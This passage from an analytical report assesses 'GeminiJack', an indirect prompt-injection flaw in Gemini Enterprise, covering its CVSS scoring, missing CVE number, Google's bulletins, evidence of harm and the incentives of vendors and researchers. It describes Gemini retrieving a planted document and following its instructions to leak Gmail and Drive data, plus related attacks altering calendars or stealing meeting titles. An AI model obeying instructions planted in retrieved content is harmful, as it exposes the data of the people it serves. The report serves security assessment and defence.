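The fifth metric records whether the flaw affects systems beyond the vulnerable one, which CVSS calls a changed scope. A changed scope is reasonable here because the flaw was in Gemini Enterprise and the stolen data came from Gmail and Drive. The last three metrics cover the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Here we assume a high loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity or availability.

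Each answer stands for a number. The four answers about difficulty give the exploitability:

$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times U$$

$U$ is 0.85 if the attack needs no user interaction and 0.62 if it does, so exploitability is 3.89 or 2.84. The impact part of the formula gives 3.99 in both cases. For a changed scope, CVSS adds the two parts, multiplies by 1.08 and rounds up to one decimal place:

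$$1.08 \times (3.99 + 3.89) = 8.51 \rightarrow 8.6$$

$$1.08 \times (3.99 + 2.84) = 7.38 \rightarrow 7.4$$

Both scores are "High". The lower one is correct under CVSS 3.1 because the attack works only if the employee runs a search, even a routine one. CVSS 4.0 handles this better because it separates passive interaction, such as ordinary use of a system, from active interaction, such as dismissing a warning. GeminiJack fits the passive category well.

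The other assumptions can matter more than the click:

| Change to the assumptions | Without interaction | With interaction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6, High | 7.4, High |
| The attack is complex | 6.8, Medium | 6.1, Medium |
| Scope is unchanged | 7.5, High | 6.5, Medium |
| The loss of confidentiality is low | 5.8, Medium | 4.7, Medium |
| The attacker can also make minor changes to data | 9.3, Critical | 8.2, High |

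Under CVSS, an attack has high complexity if it depends on conditions the attacker doesn't control. GeminiJack depended on two such conditions, because Gemini had to retrieve the planted document and then follow the instructions in it. An attacker can improve the odds, though, by planting several documents and waiting. Noma gave no success rate, so it's unclear whether GeminiJack's complexity should be rated high or low.

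The fourth row fits the theft of six meeting titles in the Nassi study. The last row is closer to Miggo's attack, where Gemini added an event to the victim's calendar. In that row, calling the attack "zero-click" does move the score into another band, so a buyer who sees such a flaw rated "Critical" should check how the scorer answered the question about user interaction.

Like the ratings in the Nassi study, a CVSS base score doesn't measure how often an attack works. It also doesn't account for whether a particular company uses the affected product.

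### CVE numbers and Google's bulletins

Companies usually track flaws by CVE number, an identifier in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. GeminiJack doesn't appear to have one. Google Cloud lists four bulletins from October 2023 to February 2026 for the platform formerly called Vertex AI, and none concerns GeminiJack. The 30 general bulletins that Google Cloud published from 29 June to 28 October 2026 mention neither GeminiJack nor prompt injection. A company that needs to be certain would also need to search the general bulletins from around December 2025, when Noma published its report.

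Google sometimes publishes a bulletin months after it patches a flaw. One dated 4 September 2026 describes a flaw in another cloud product that Google had patched on 11 December 2025, almost nine months earlier. An entry for GeminiJack could still appear, though that becomes less likely with time.

SecurityWeek's *Google Cloud to Assign CVEs to Critical Vulnerabilities* reports that Google Cloud decided to give CVE numbers to critical flaws even when customers don't need to act, so the fact that customers had nothing to install doesn't explain why GeminiJack has no number. GeminiJack may not have counted as critical, since its likely score of 7.4 is only "High", but Google Cloud also numbers many flaws it rates "High". One of these, a confused deputy flaw in a tool for connecting business applications, let an attacker read internal Google files through an email attachment. GeminiJack was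 also a confused deputy flaw, with a language model as the deputy. Perhaps Google reserves CVE numbers for flaws in conventional code and treats planted instructions as a risk to manage, but it hasn't published such a rule.

A search for CVE numbers in Gemini Enterprise can turn up CVE-2026-1727, which is unrelated to GeminiJack. It affects the same product under its old name, Agentspace, and Google fixed it around 12 December 2025, four days after Noma's announcement. VulDB's *Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise up to 11/11 Agentspace Service information disclosure* describes how the service stored error logs and imported data in cloud folders with predictable names, so an attacker could create a folder with the right name first and receive the victim's files. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-1727* gives this flaw a CVSS 4.0 score of 9.1, which doesn't apply to GeminiJack. A supplier who cites the fix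 for CVE-2026-1727 hasn't answered a question about planted documents.

GeminiJack is also easy to miss because it has no CVE number. Tools that check a company's products against the CVE catalogue won't find it, and neither will a supplier questionnaire that covers only open CVEs, so a buyer should ask about it by name.

### Whether anyone was harmed

"Hazard" is a better label for GeminiJack than the OECD monitor's "AI incident", because the accounts describe a demonstration by researchers and no actual victim. One of the machine-written classifications behind the "AI incident" label is based only on the claim that harm "has occurred or was possible".

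Google could reduce the uncertainty by saying whether it found evidence that anyone had exploited GeminiJack. When it fixed flaws in Looker Studio, its tool for business reports, Google Cloud stated in a September 2025 bulletin that it had "found no evidence of exploitation". The press accounts of GeminiJack quote no such statement. It would be only as reliable as the logs behind it, but it would show that Google had checked.

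According to Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026), the company's threat intelligence teams searched the public web for known patterns of indirect prompt injection. Such a search can show whether attackers try the technique on websites, but it can't find instructions planted in a document that a stranger has shared with one employee.

### What each side gains

Most of the findings in the table come from companies that sell security products and benefit when a flaw sounds alarming. A name like GeminiJack and the words "zero-click" attract reporters. Some of these companies also rate the severity of the flaws they find. Tenable rated the browsing flaw "High" based on access to a test user's saved information and location. It also said an attacker might be able to move into other Google services, but it hadn't demonstrated this.

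Google, by contrast, benefits from labels that make a flaw sound less serious. It sells the assistants, classifies the reports and decides what to pay, and the Cloud programme's rules leave payment "entirely at our discretion". Calling a filmed attack "theoretical", as Google did after the Nassi study, does the company no harm and may reassure customers.

The most useful statements are those that go against the speaker's interest. Google had no commercial reason to confirm that Noma's account was accurate, so its confirmation deserves a lot of weight. So do Levi's admission that Noma hadn't verified how much data one request could carry and Tenable's report that its own browsing attack had stopped working. A bounty is good evidence that Google took a finding seriously, since it paid someone who was about to publish. The lack of a reported bounty is weaker evidence that Google didn't, because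 a researcher may not mention a payment, and Google turns down some reports because it sees no practical fix.
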